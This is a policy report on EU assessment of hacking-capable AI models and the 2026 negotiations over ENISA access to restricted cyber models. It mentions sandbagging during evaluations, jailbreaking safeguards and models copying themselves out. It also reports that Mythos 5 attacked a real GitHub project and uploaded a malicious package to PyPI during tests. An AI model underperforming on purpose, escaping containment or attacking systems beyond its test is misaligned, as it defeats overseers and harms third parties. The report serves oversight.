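**This step is to check how many attempts, how much computing time and which tools the testers gave the model, and whether more would have raised its score.** If the score was still rising when the tests stopped, it shows only the minimum that the model can do. Other signs of too little effort include testing the public version, which refuses to hack, instead of one with few or no safeguards, and giving testers only a few days. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and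 test methods. It also requires providers to guard against sandbagging, which is when a model underperforms on purpose during a test.

The Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to see what the test looked like, but too few to reliably find occasional faults. If a software bug spoiled one run in ten, five random samples would miss it 59 per cent of the time, and 30 would miss it about 4 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should do so for any test that the release decision depends on.

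Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* that benchmark scores alone are not enough to judge a model. They propose checking whether a test measures what it should, whether repeated runs agree and whether an outsider could reproduce the result. For agents, they examine the whole sequence of actions as well as the final result. This matters in hacking tests, because an agent can break into several machines and still miss its final target. Raza and colleagues have not yet validated their framework in practice, so its numerical cut-offs deserve less weight than the checks.

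### Risk tiers and safeguards

The provider judges the results against risk tiers defined in its Framework. The tiers for cyber offence must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. One tier might begin when a model completes half of a fixed set of intrusion tasks, and a higher one when it takes over a well-defended test network without human help. The Framework also outlines the safeguards the provider would need at each tier.

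Because the provider writes the tiers, it could be tempted to move one after a bad result. The Code lets it update the Framework at any time, as long as it records the change and the reasons in a changelog. An assessor should ask when the provider set each tier and when it ran the tests. A tier that moved between the first results and the release needs a very good explanation. A tier defined in vague terms, such as "significant help to attackers", is also weak if the provider has no test for it, because the provider can always claim that the model is still below it.

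Common safeguards against cyber misuse include training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. Under the Code, safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model ignores its rules) or retraining the model. In the Model Report, the provider must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. If the difference is large, the provider's case depends mostly on the safeguards.

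**The assessor should then ask how long a skilled tester took to get past the safeguards, and what the model could do afterwards.** A 99 per cent refusal rate on plainly malicious requests is a weak answer, because a real attacker would present the work as an authorised security check or split it into harmless-looking pieces. Providers that publish their weights have a harder case to make, because they can't enforce safeguards on downloaded copies.

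### Protecting the weights

These safeguards are of little use if someone steals the weights. The Code therefore requires each provider to set a Security Goal, which states which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover at least insiders and non-state outsiders. Samwald and colleagues define the outsiders as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group has its own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the provider. A provider has to include foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack.

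To meet the goal, the provider keeps a register of every place that stores the weights, encrypts the weights, and checks at least every six months who has access. It also screens staff who could reach the weights and isolates running models so that they cannot copy themselves out. A provider can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in the Model Report.

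An assessor of a model that can break into company networks should ask whether the Security Goal covers attacks by states and, if not, why the provider doesn't expect states to try. A list of policies and certificates is a weak answer because it doesn't show that the defences work. A report from an exercise in which hired attackers tried to reach the weights, with a record of what the provider then fixed, would be better evidence.

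A model is exempt from these security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Thieves would gain little from stealing a model worse than one they can get for free. But a model can be weaker than an open model on most tasks and still be better at hacking. An assessor should ask which open model the provider used for the comparison and how the two performed on cyber tests.

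### The release decision and who is responsible

Under the Code, the provider may go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

Suppose a tier begins at a 50 per cent success rate and the model solves 45 of 100 independent hacking tasks. With so few tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 35 to 55 per cent. The test therefore can't rule out that the model has reached the tier, and a provider that reports the model as safely below it hasn't accounted for this uncertainty.

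**An assessor can test the decision by asking the company what result would have stopped the release.** If nobody there can name one, the company probably decided before it did the assessment. Saying that competitors sell equally dangerous models is also a weak answer, because those companies may have misjudged the risk too. The Model Report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, so an assessor can check later whether any of them has occurred.

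Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for these judgements. It distinguishes between overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring how others manage it, and assuring the board that the arrangements work. In one setup that satisfies the Code, a board committee oversees risk and the head of research or product manages it. An executive with no responsibility for research or products does the monitoring, and the head of internal audit provides the assurance.

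The Framework has to describe how the company divides these responsibilities, but it doesn't have to name the people. **An assessor should ask who approved the cyber assessment, who could have delayed the release, and whom they report to.** If the head of product also monitors the product's risks, nobody independent is checking the work. The company's leadership must also ensure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power, since a risk officer who can't test the model has to rely on what the product team reports.

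### When outsiders must test the model

In addition to the provider's own tests, qualified external evaluators must test the model for systemic risks. They must be financially and operationally independent of the provider and free to reach their own conclusions. The provider must give them enough time, information and access. Where appropriate, this access includes the model's written reasoning and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

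The Code allows two exceptions. The first applies if the provider searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. A provider that began searching shortly before the planned release has a weak case for this exception. A provider that relies on it must treat the missing tests as an additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

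The second exception applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider makes the comparison itself, using quick benchmarks and what it knows about the two models. The new model must not score higher by more than a negligible margin, although the provider can disregard minor improvements that do not materially increase the risk. Any model on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the provider knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. These conditions are less strict than the Future of Life Institute (2025) suggests when it describes the new model as "already proven comparably safe".

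A new flagship model will rarely qualify for the exception, because it is usually more capable than its predecessors. The exception is more useful for smaller and cheaper models. But a developer could release several models, each slightly more capable than the one before, and use each as the reference for the next. After a few releases, the newest model could be well ahead of anything that external evaluators have tested. An assessor can detect this by comparing the newest model directly with the last one they examined.

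The provider chooses the evaluators and explains its choice in the Model Report, which also includes their reports as far as confidentiality allows. The provider can describe the evaluators' access itself or have them describe it to the AI Office directly. The evaluators' own account is more useful to an assessor, because most of the other information in the file comes from the provider.

### What is public and what only the AI Office sees

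The public sees much less than the AI Office. A provider has to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A published summary of a Model Report must still describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. For a "similarly safe or safer" model, the provider does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report.

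The full Model Report contains all relevant test results, samples, details of how the model's weights are secured, and an outline of the provider's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The AI Office can also request a detailed description of the model's architecture and records of key risk decisions. Article 55 places this material, including trade secrets, under the Act's confidentiality rules. Outside researchers can run their own tests on a released model, but they can't learn from a general summary how much effort the provider put into its tests.

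### Who signed, and what the others must show

By January 2026, the signatories of the voluntary Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and the German company Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either.

xAI's partial signature makes little difference to security supervision because it covers the safety chapter, which deals with Article 55. According to the European Commission, the other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern the duties of all general-purpose providers under Article 53.

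Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to argue that it complies with the Act, but the AI Office can still find that it has broken the law. The Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 55 reserves the presumption of conformity, under which regulators assume that a provider complies, for those that follow European harmonised standards, technical standards that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. The 2026 amendments to the Act also deny codes this effect. However, the Georgetown University research centre CSET writes that the Code does offer a "presumption of conformity", and Gardhouse and colleagues agree.

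A company that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. Meta, for example, could submit its own risk policy and test results in whatever form it likes. All four duties still apply to it, and an assessor can ask it the same questions about scenarios, tests, tiers and safeguards. The main practical difference is that Article 55 sets no date for this demonstration, so the AI Office might have no equivalent of a Model Report on release day unless it asks for one.

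### Too little guidance on how to do it

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents from several jurisdictions, including the Code. It found "insufficient operational guidance" for assessing risk, even though the documents prescribe the structure of an assessment in detail. The cyber example supports this finding. The Code requires a provider to set measurable tiers, use state-of-the-art elicitation and leave an appropriate safety margin, but it does not specify where a tier should lie, when elicitation is sufficient or how wide the margin should be.

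Under the Code, trigger points are the moments at which a provider runs its lighter tests. Kyrychenko and colleagues misread them as compute thresholds at which additional legal duties begin. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that providers' wide discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents.

There is a good argument for leaving providers some discretion, because testing methods change quickly and a fixed list of hacking tests from July 2025 would already be out of date. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would probably push leading companies towards safer practices. But this guest commentary appeared two days after the Code, so it could not draw on evidence of how companies behaved under it.

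METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to supply the missing detail by publishing a free template for a Framework and Model Report in August 2025. In a later version, METR (2025) interprets the requirement for a "high-level description" of risk processes to mean that a Framework should explain how the company will meet each of Commitments 2 to 6, from identifying risks to protecting the weights. This reading is sensible, but it doesn't bind providers or the AI Office.

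The Commission has begun to respond with its own interpretive reports. One of these, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets Commitment 8 by analysing its wording, context and purpose and comparing it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends what providers should do first and gives a detailed checklist for dividing responsibilities.

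An assessor can use that checklist to judge whether a company has separated the people who build a model from those who monitor its risks. It won't help with technical judgements, such as whether the testers tried hard enough to make the model hack. The AI Office can compare files from different companies to help make those judgements. If one developer gave its model 50 attempts at each hacking task and another allowed only one, the AI Office can ask the second developer to explain why.

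## Seeking access by agreement: the restricted cyber models of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built models with hacking abilities that they offered only to selected users. Until 2 August the Commission had no power to demand access, so EU bodies could test these models only if the developers agreed. ENISA eventually received models from both companies, and the negotiations are the best evidence so far of what voluntary transparency can achieve.

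### April and May: a closed model and an unsolicited offer

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations to find and repair flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. These are the company's claims, but the software's maintainers have patched the examples it described, so at least those flaws were real.

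The announcement mentioned talks with US officials but none with European officials. Anthropic at first reserved the model almost exclusively for American organisations, according to La Gazette France's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*.

On 6 May the European Parliament's internal market committee heard from EU officials about Mythos and its cyber risks. LaCasse writes in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic declined to take part because the invitation had reportedly come "at short notice". Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the committee that her office had held some discussions with the company but had not obtained access. That month 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen, calling for ENISA to get the model.

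On 7 May, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) presents as part of a programme for security teams. By 11 May, OpenAI had offered the model to the Commission without waiting for a request. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcomed the offer and said that "four to five meetings" with Anthropic had not reached the same stage.

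It's not clear that Anthropic had refused anything by then. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, Regnier avoided the question. Cyber Daily reported that the two sides had not yet discussed access.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be open. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led its talks with the EU, said the company was contacting member states and wanted to help defend Europe's institutions and utilities. Deutsche Telekom, BBVA and Telefónica already had GPT-5.5, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*. A company seeking customers like these benefits from being on good terms with the EU, especially while its main rival is not. Its openness in May is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if a test might reduce its sales.

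### June: an offer to ENISA, then a US ban

In late May, after lobbying from the EU, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Brandstätter's *EU cybersecurity agency set to get access to Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had made the offer to the Commission.

Some accounts reported Anthropic's offer of Mythos to ENISA as if the agency already had access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that ENISA had received the model, and CEPS also wrote that Anthropic had shared it with the agency after some weeks of talks. But an ENISA source said at the time that access "has not yet been confirmed", according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access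 to its Mythos model*. The two sides were still negotiating the terms and how the European side would keep its access secure.

In early June, Anthropic also released two models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the company has said they are the same underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos 5.

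On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to use a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

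The order used export law in a new way. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau had said that using software over the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has challenged the order in court. If the department's reading stands, the US government would have a legal basis for cutting off foreign users, including EU agencies, from other American models too.

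On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June the government lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 became publicly available again, but only approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

The controls explain only part of ENISA's wait, because they lasted 18 days and more than three months passed between the offer and the Commission's confirmation of access. Anthropic says the controls did not cover its other models, so ENISA could in principle have tested the older Mythos Preview in the meantime. But Anthropic had just received the order and had good reason to be cautious about giving a similar model to foreign bodies. Kumari writes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that after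 the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government on expanding access to Mythos 5. Nobody outside the talks knows how much Washington, Anthropic and the EU each contributed to the delay in July and August.

### September: what ENISA received

On 10 September, Regnier announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. He said the agency had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Newman (2026) adds in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber.

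| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First restricted cyber model | Mythos Preview, 7 April | GPT-5.5-Cyber, 7 May |
| Offer to the EU | Late May | By 11 May |
| Intended recipient at the time of the offer | ENISA | AI Office |
| Recipient the Commission confirmed | ENISA | ENISA |
| Versions the Commission confirmed | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra |
| Wait after the first restricted model | About five months | Not public |
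| Wait after the release of the newest version received | About three months | About a week |
| Version known to be withheld | Mythos 5.1 | None reported |

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts a wait of about a week for Astra with five months for Mythos. That exaggerates the difference, because it counts Anthropic's wait from the release of its first restricted model and OpenAI's from the release of its newest. Anthropic's wait was about three months when counted from the release of Mythos 5. The Commission has not published a date when ENISA could start work on OpenAI's first restricted model, so the length of that wait is unknown.

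Sharing Mythos 5 was also harder than sharing Astra, because Anthropic has never made Mythos generally available, whereas OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. If ENISA received the same version of Astra as other customers, OpenAI conceded little by providing it within a week. OpenAI was still more forthcoming than Anthropic, since it made the first offer and there are no reports that it held back a newer version.

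OpenAI's change of recipient has had less attention. In May the company planned to give the AI Office access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026). Regnier then said that the Commission had not decided who would get access, and named the AI Office, ENISA and DG Connect (the Commission's digital department) as candidates. In September he named only ENISA, which has no enforcement power. The AI Office does have that power, but its own access to the models has not been publicly confirmed.

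Neither the companies nor the Commission has published the terms of access. Several facts that would show how much ENISA's tests are worth are therefore unknown:

- which safeguards were switched on in the version that ENISA received
- how many attempts and how much computing time the agency could use, and whether it could read the model's reasoning
- whether it may pass its results to the AI Office or publish them
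- why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

The safeguards matter most, because a filtered version can hide what the model can do. In July 2026 Mythos 5 attacked a real software project on the code-hosting site GitHub during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic said the safeguards of its general-release models were off in the test. Kumari reports that when the company replayed the test from one point in the record, the model began the attack in 83 per cent of runs. Someone testing a version with more safeguards might never have seen this behaviour.

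### Whether the AI Act compelled any of it

The public evidence indicates that the developers gave all of this access voluntarily. Both companies made their offers before the Commission gained the power to compel them on 2 August. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 after that date, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and mentioned no formal decision. The exclusion of Mythos 5.1 also suggests that the access was negotiated, because a regulator using its own powers would have had little reason to leave out the newest version. Uuk reports that campaigners were still urging the Commission in late November to move from information requests to evaluations. The Commission may have made a confidential demand, but no published evidence points to one.

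The prospect of being forced to give access may still have helped. In May Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. By September the Commission also had a reasonable legal argument, since any sale of Fable 5 in the EU arguably put the underlying model on the market there. But the Commission has not said whether the threat changed Anthropic's mind, and OpenAI made its offer almost three months before the powers began.

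The Commission's power to evaluate a model comes from Article 92 of the AI Act, and ENISA does not share it. The Next Web instead credits Article 55, which only imposes duties on providers, with letting regulators examine models. It also presents the arrangement as an early example of the AI Act being applied, while calling it voluntary. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can set conditions on a test or end it, and the AI Act gives ENISA no means of objecting.

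### The developers' case for restricting access

Anthropic's main argument for restricting access is that it gives the organisations that maintain widely used software time to find and fix flaws before most attackers have an equivalent tool. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The company also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. Engineers and attackers can make the same request to find a flaw, so a filter that stops attackers will often hinder engineers too.

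Each additional user also creates another way for access to leak. Glasswing partners use the model through Anthropic's own service or large cloud platforms. If ENISA does the same, it won't hold the model's weights and so can't lose them. But someone who stole an employee's login could use the model until Anthropic noticed. The agency's test results could be valuable to a thief too, since they might include working attacks on software flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

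The EU had to solve this problem too. When journalists asked in May how it would protect its access, Regnier said only that the Commission would take the necessary precautions. A source close to the talks told Pisonero Hernández in early June that "an appropriate framework guaranteeing secure access" still had to be put in place. The EU therefore probably caused some of the delay after the offer.

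The risk of leaks justifies vetting ENISA, but it is a weak reason to exclude the agency. By early June Anthropic had already extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). If each recipient independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak among 200 recipients would be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.999^200). Adding one more recipient would raise that by less than a tenth of a percentage point. ENISA may be a more attractive target than the average company, but it would have to be many times more likely to leak to raise the overall risk much.

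A better explanation for ENISA's late arrival is that Anthropic designed Glasswing for organisations that maintain important software. The company estimated that a major attack on most of the partners added in June could affect more than 100 million people. ENISA advises and tests, so it did not fit the programme's purpose well, however trustworthy it was.

American law is the hardest constraint for a developer to negotiate away. After the Commerce Department's June order, Anthropic could not have kept a promise to ENISA without breaking US law. The US government can also influence releases without a formal order. According to Mondaq, another developer said on 26 June that it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were.

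### The EU's case for access

The EU wanted access to defend European systems and to find out what the models can do. The first purpose was more prominent in the public debate, but the evidence for it is mixed.

Europe's infrastructure is exposed. In an ENISA survey, 45 per cent of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 43 per cent had carried out no cybersecurity assessment in a year. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) points out that these firms run systems for other organisations, so their customers are exposed too. Attackers may need only days, or occasionally minutes, to exploit a flaw once it becomes public.

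A provider that takes three months to install an existing patch gains little from a model that finds more flaws. Anthropic and ENISA both think the slow part is the work after a flaw is found, such as checking reports and getting fixes installed. At the May hearing, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said that companies were already patching their systems successfully with less advanced models. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, told the same hearing that Europe must not forget "to do the basics".

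The argument from unequal defence is stronger, though it has limits too. When Microsoft or Apple repairs its software with help from Mythos, European users also receive the repair. Software used mainly in Europe, such as a national railway's signalling system, gets this help only if its own maintainers have access. For the first two months, Anthropic alone decided who had access, and Axios reports that organisations spent that time lobbying the company. The June expansion to organisations in more than 15 countries and OpenAI's direct supply to European companies reduced the inequality, but the US export controls then showed how quickly American organisations could regain the advantage.

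The case for access is strongest when the purpose is oversight. Slow patching in Europe has no bearing on whether a public body should check a developer's claims about a dangerous model, and giving the model to a bank or telecoms company does not help the Commission supervise it. But ENISA may use Mythos only for defence, according to Techzine. The full terms have not been published, so it is unclear whether ENISA may measure how well the model can carry out attacks, which is what a supervisor most needs to know.

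### What voluntary access cannot guarantee

A voluntary agreement cannot guarantee that a public body will see a model in time to influence its release. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, three months before the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company also made Mythos 5 available in its security product, Claude Security, on 21 August. ENISA may have begun work shortly before the Commission's confirmation on 10 September, but paying customers probably had the model's abilities first. Anything ENISA found could still lead to better safeguards, but it came too late to affect the original release decision.

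The developer also chooses which version an agency gets. By the time ENISA's access became public, Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.1, which has different safeguards. ENISA's results for Mythos 5 may not hold for the newer model, and the agency can't tell how much the two models differ without testing both. Good earlier relations with a developer do not seem to secure access to its next model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested the original Mythos early on, did not get Mythos 5.1 either, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Business Standard.

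That may have changed in October, when Anthropic reorganised its scheme for security professionals into three tiers. All three include Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into one of them. If ENISA counts as a member, it should now be able to use the newer version. The announcement doesn't mention ENISA, and Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

The depth of an agency's access is harder for outsiders to judge than its timing or the model version. A developer can truthfully announce that a public agency is testing its model while limiting the agency to a filtered version and a few hundred attempts. Publishing the terms would help and carry little risk, since knowing the number of attempts and the active safeguards would not help an attacker build a weapon. Until someone publishes them, outsiders who know that ENISA has access can tell very little about how thoroughly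 it can test.

Continued access depends on governments as well as developers. The June order took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline for every customer, and another order could interrupt an ENISA test. The Commission's legal powers would not fully solve this, because a company facing an EU demand for access and a US ban on providing it would have to break one of the two laws.

The Commission and ENISA are drafting a blueprint for structured access, which would let selected users access restricted models under agreed security conditions. The blueprint and the secure testing platform due by the end of 2026 should remove the delays caused by Europe's lack of preparation and weaken one of the developers' reasons for refusing access. But the blueprint cannot force developers to grant access or stop the US government from intervening. ENISA has also begun testing models from the French company Mistral,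 according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). A European developer is less exposed to a US government order, but tests of its models can't show what Mythos or Astra can do.

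## What ENISA tests and how its findings are used

Testing a model that can hack means one of two things. Staff can use the model to look for flaws in a piece of European software, or they can evaluate the model itself by measuring which attacks it can carry out, how often it succeeds and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. ENISA has confirmed that it uses models to find flaws in software, but it has not published any measurement of how dangerous a model is.

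### Finding flaws and measuring danger

The European Commission makes the same distinction in a footnote to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Testing AI for cyber resilience is meant to show whether a model suits a particular security task, while evaluation under the AI Act is meant to assess the model's risks and whether the provider's safeguards work. According to the footnote, the two require "different skills and resources".

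A team that only wants to find flaws can pick any important program, run the model until it reports something useful, and stop. Measuring how dangerous a model is requires a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and enough effort to draw out the model's full abilities. If testers hide 50 flaws in a program and a new model finds 30 where last year's model found 10, they can tell how much better the new one is at finding them. An agency that finds four previously unknown flaws in real software can't calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many the model missed.

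The UK publishes results from tests of models' hacking abilities, such as the one in Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026). In its plan, the European Commission cites measurements from the UK's AI Security Institute of how quickly models are learning to complete longer hacking tasks without help.

At EU level, the AI Office is responsible for measuring how dangerous models are. It has hired a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini to develop tests of models' offensive abilities, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*.

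ENISA's known uses of advanced models are defensive. Clubic reports that ENISA and CERT-EU have used them since July to monitor the EU institutions continuously. The most worrying published facts about Mythos 5 came from Anthropic, not ENISA. According to The Next Web, the day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic disclosed that the model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, during a misconfigured test.

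### Four flaws in an EU project

The best-documented example of ENISA's work became public in September. According to Clubic, citing Politico, ENISA used an advanced OpenAI model to analyse the code of an EU project and found four flaws. ENISA had access to the model through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved security teams. ENISA and CERT-EU confirmed the work to Politico.

The most serious flaw, CVE-2026-73431, was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking software vulnerabilities. When users activate an account or forget their password, the program sends them a link that should work only once. Versions up to 5.5.1 did not check whether someone had already used the link. An attacker who found an old link, for instance in a compromised mailbox, could reset the password and take over the account repeatedly. The flaw's severity score is 8.8 out of 10, near the top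 of the "high" range.

ENISA has not described how it handled each flaw, but a finding like this normally goes through these steps:

1. **Finding.** The model reads the source code and reports a suspected flaw, with the relevant lines and an explanation.
2. **Confirmation.** A person reproduces the problem on a private copy of the program, in this case by using a reset link and then trying it again.
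3. **Disclosure.** The finder tells the program's maintainers privately so that they can act before attackers learn of the flaw.
4. **Repair.** The maintainers write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else.
5. **Publication.** The maintainers release the new version and describe the flaw under a CVE number, which lets everyone refer to it by the same name.
6. **Installation.** Each organisation that runs the program installs the new version. Until it does, its copy stays vulnerable, and attackers now know where to look.

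The maintainers have fixed all four flaws, and OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* links to the published fixes. That completes the fifth step but not necessarily the sixth.

Confirming a suspected flaw can take a lot of work. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the software on MikroTik's internet routers, and checked each suspected flaw on real systems. After MikroTik released fixes, the team also confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

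According to OpenAI's account of a joint report from November, ENISA and CERT-EU have since worked on a larger scale, reviewing 27 software projects with several frontier models, including OpenAI's own. Maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95 per cent, or about 84. This is a good result for defenders, who lose a lot of time to false alarms, but it doesn't measure what share of all the flaws the models found. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in reporting good results.

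These repairs are useful whatever they reveal about the models. CERT-EU writes in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that flaws in internet-facing software were, for the second year running, the most damaging way into the EU institutions' networks.

As evidence of a model's danger, the Vulnerability-Lookup case shows only a minimum. With expert help, an OpenAI model can find a serious error in source code that it is able to read. The error was in the program's logic, which scanners that look for known bad patterns often miss. But the case leaves open most of what the AI Office would need to know:

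- whether the model could have carried out the attack itself, on a live system whose code it could not read
- how much of the work ENISA's experts did
- whether an older or freely available model would have found the same flaw, in which case the newer model added little danger
- whether the safeguards would have stopped a criminal, since ENISA was an approved user

It isn't clear which model found the flaws. Clubic says the EU gained access to OpenAI's tool in July, but OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber only on 10 August, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

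ENISA could use the case to measure how well models find flaws, with fairly little work. The flawed version of the program still exists, so the agency could give it to several models, let each try 20 times without help, and count how often each finds the four flaws. It would have to use models trained before September, because later models' training data may include descriptions of the flaws.

### When exploits exist before fixes

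ENISA (2026) published *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* on 7 July, the same day as the Action Plan. The paper contains recommendations for authorities and companies, not test results. ENISA made its last edits on 18 and 19 June, before it had access to OpenAI's restricted models or Mythos 5. The paper therefore draws on ENISA's discussions with national authorities and industry, and on other organisations' research.

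A main concern in those discussions was "negative time-to-exploit". Time-to-exploit is the time between the release of a fix and the first working attack on the flaw. It is negative when attackers have an exploit before a fix is released. For example, if criminals can exploit a flaw in hospital software from 1 March, the manufacturer releases a fix on 20 March, and the hospital installs it on 20 June, the hospital is exposed for 111 days. Faster patching could remove up to 92 of those days, but the hospital would still be exposed for the 19 days before the fix was released.

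Such attacks existed long before AI, but they took skilled work, which gave manufacturers a chance to repair flaws before anyone attacked. ENISA cites the Dutch cybersecurity centre's warning that autonomous agents can now go from discovering a flaw to producing a working attack at machine speed. Releasing a fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the manufacturer changed.

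Patching can't protect anyone during those first 19 days, so ENISA advises organisations to assume that intruders may already be inside their networks. It also advises them to detect unusual behaviour within minutes and to divide their networks into separately guarded parts, so that someone who breaks into one machine can't reach the rest.

ENISA considers the work after discovery the slow part, and figures from industry help explain why. An industry representative told ENISA that their organisation recorded about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025, close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and then, with frontier AI tools, about 500 a day. If each took half an hour to check, 500 a day would keep more than 30 people busy full-time. This is one unnamed organisation's account, and it's unclear how many of the 500 a day were confirmed flaws.

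Open-source projects have already struggled with the volume of vulnerability reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their disclosure programme in January 2026 because they could not keep up with the reports, many of which were poor. ENISA has since heard from industry that the quality of AI-generated reports has improved considerably. This only partly helps maintainers, because they can quickly reject a bad report but have to repair a real flaw.

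ENISA expects that models anyone can download may match the restricted ones within 9 to 12 months. If so, defenders have until roughly mid-2027 to fix the flaws that Mythos and similar models can find. The agency adds that skilled security experts can already achieve comparable results with existing models, so some attackers may not need to wait.

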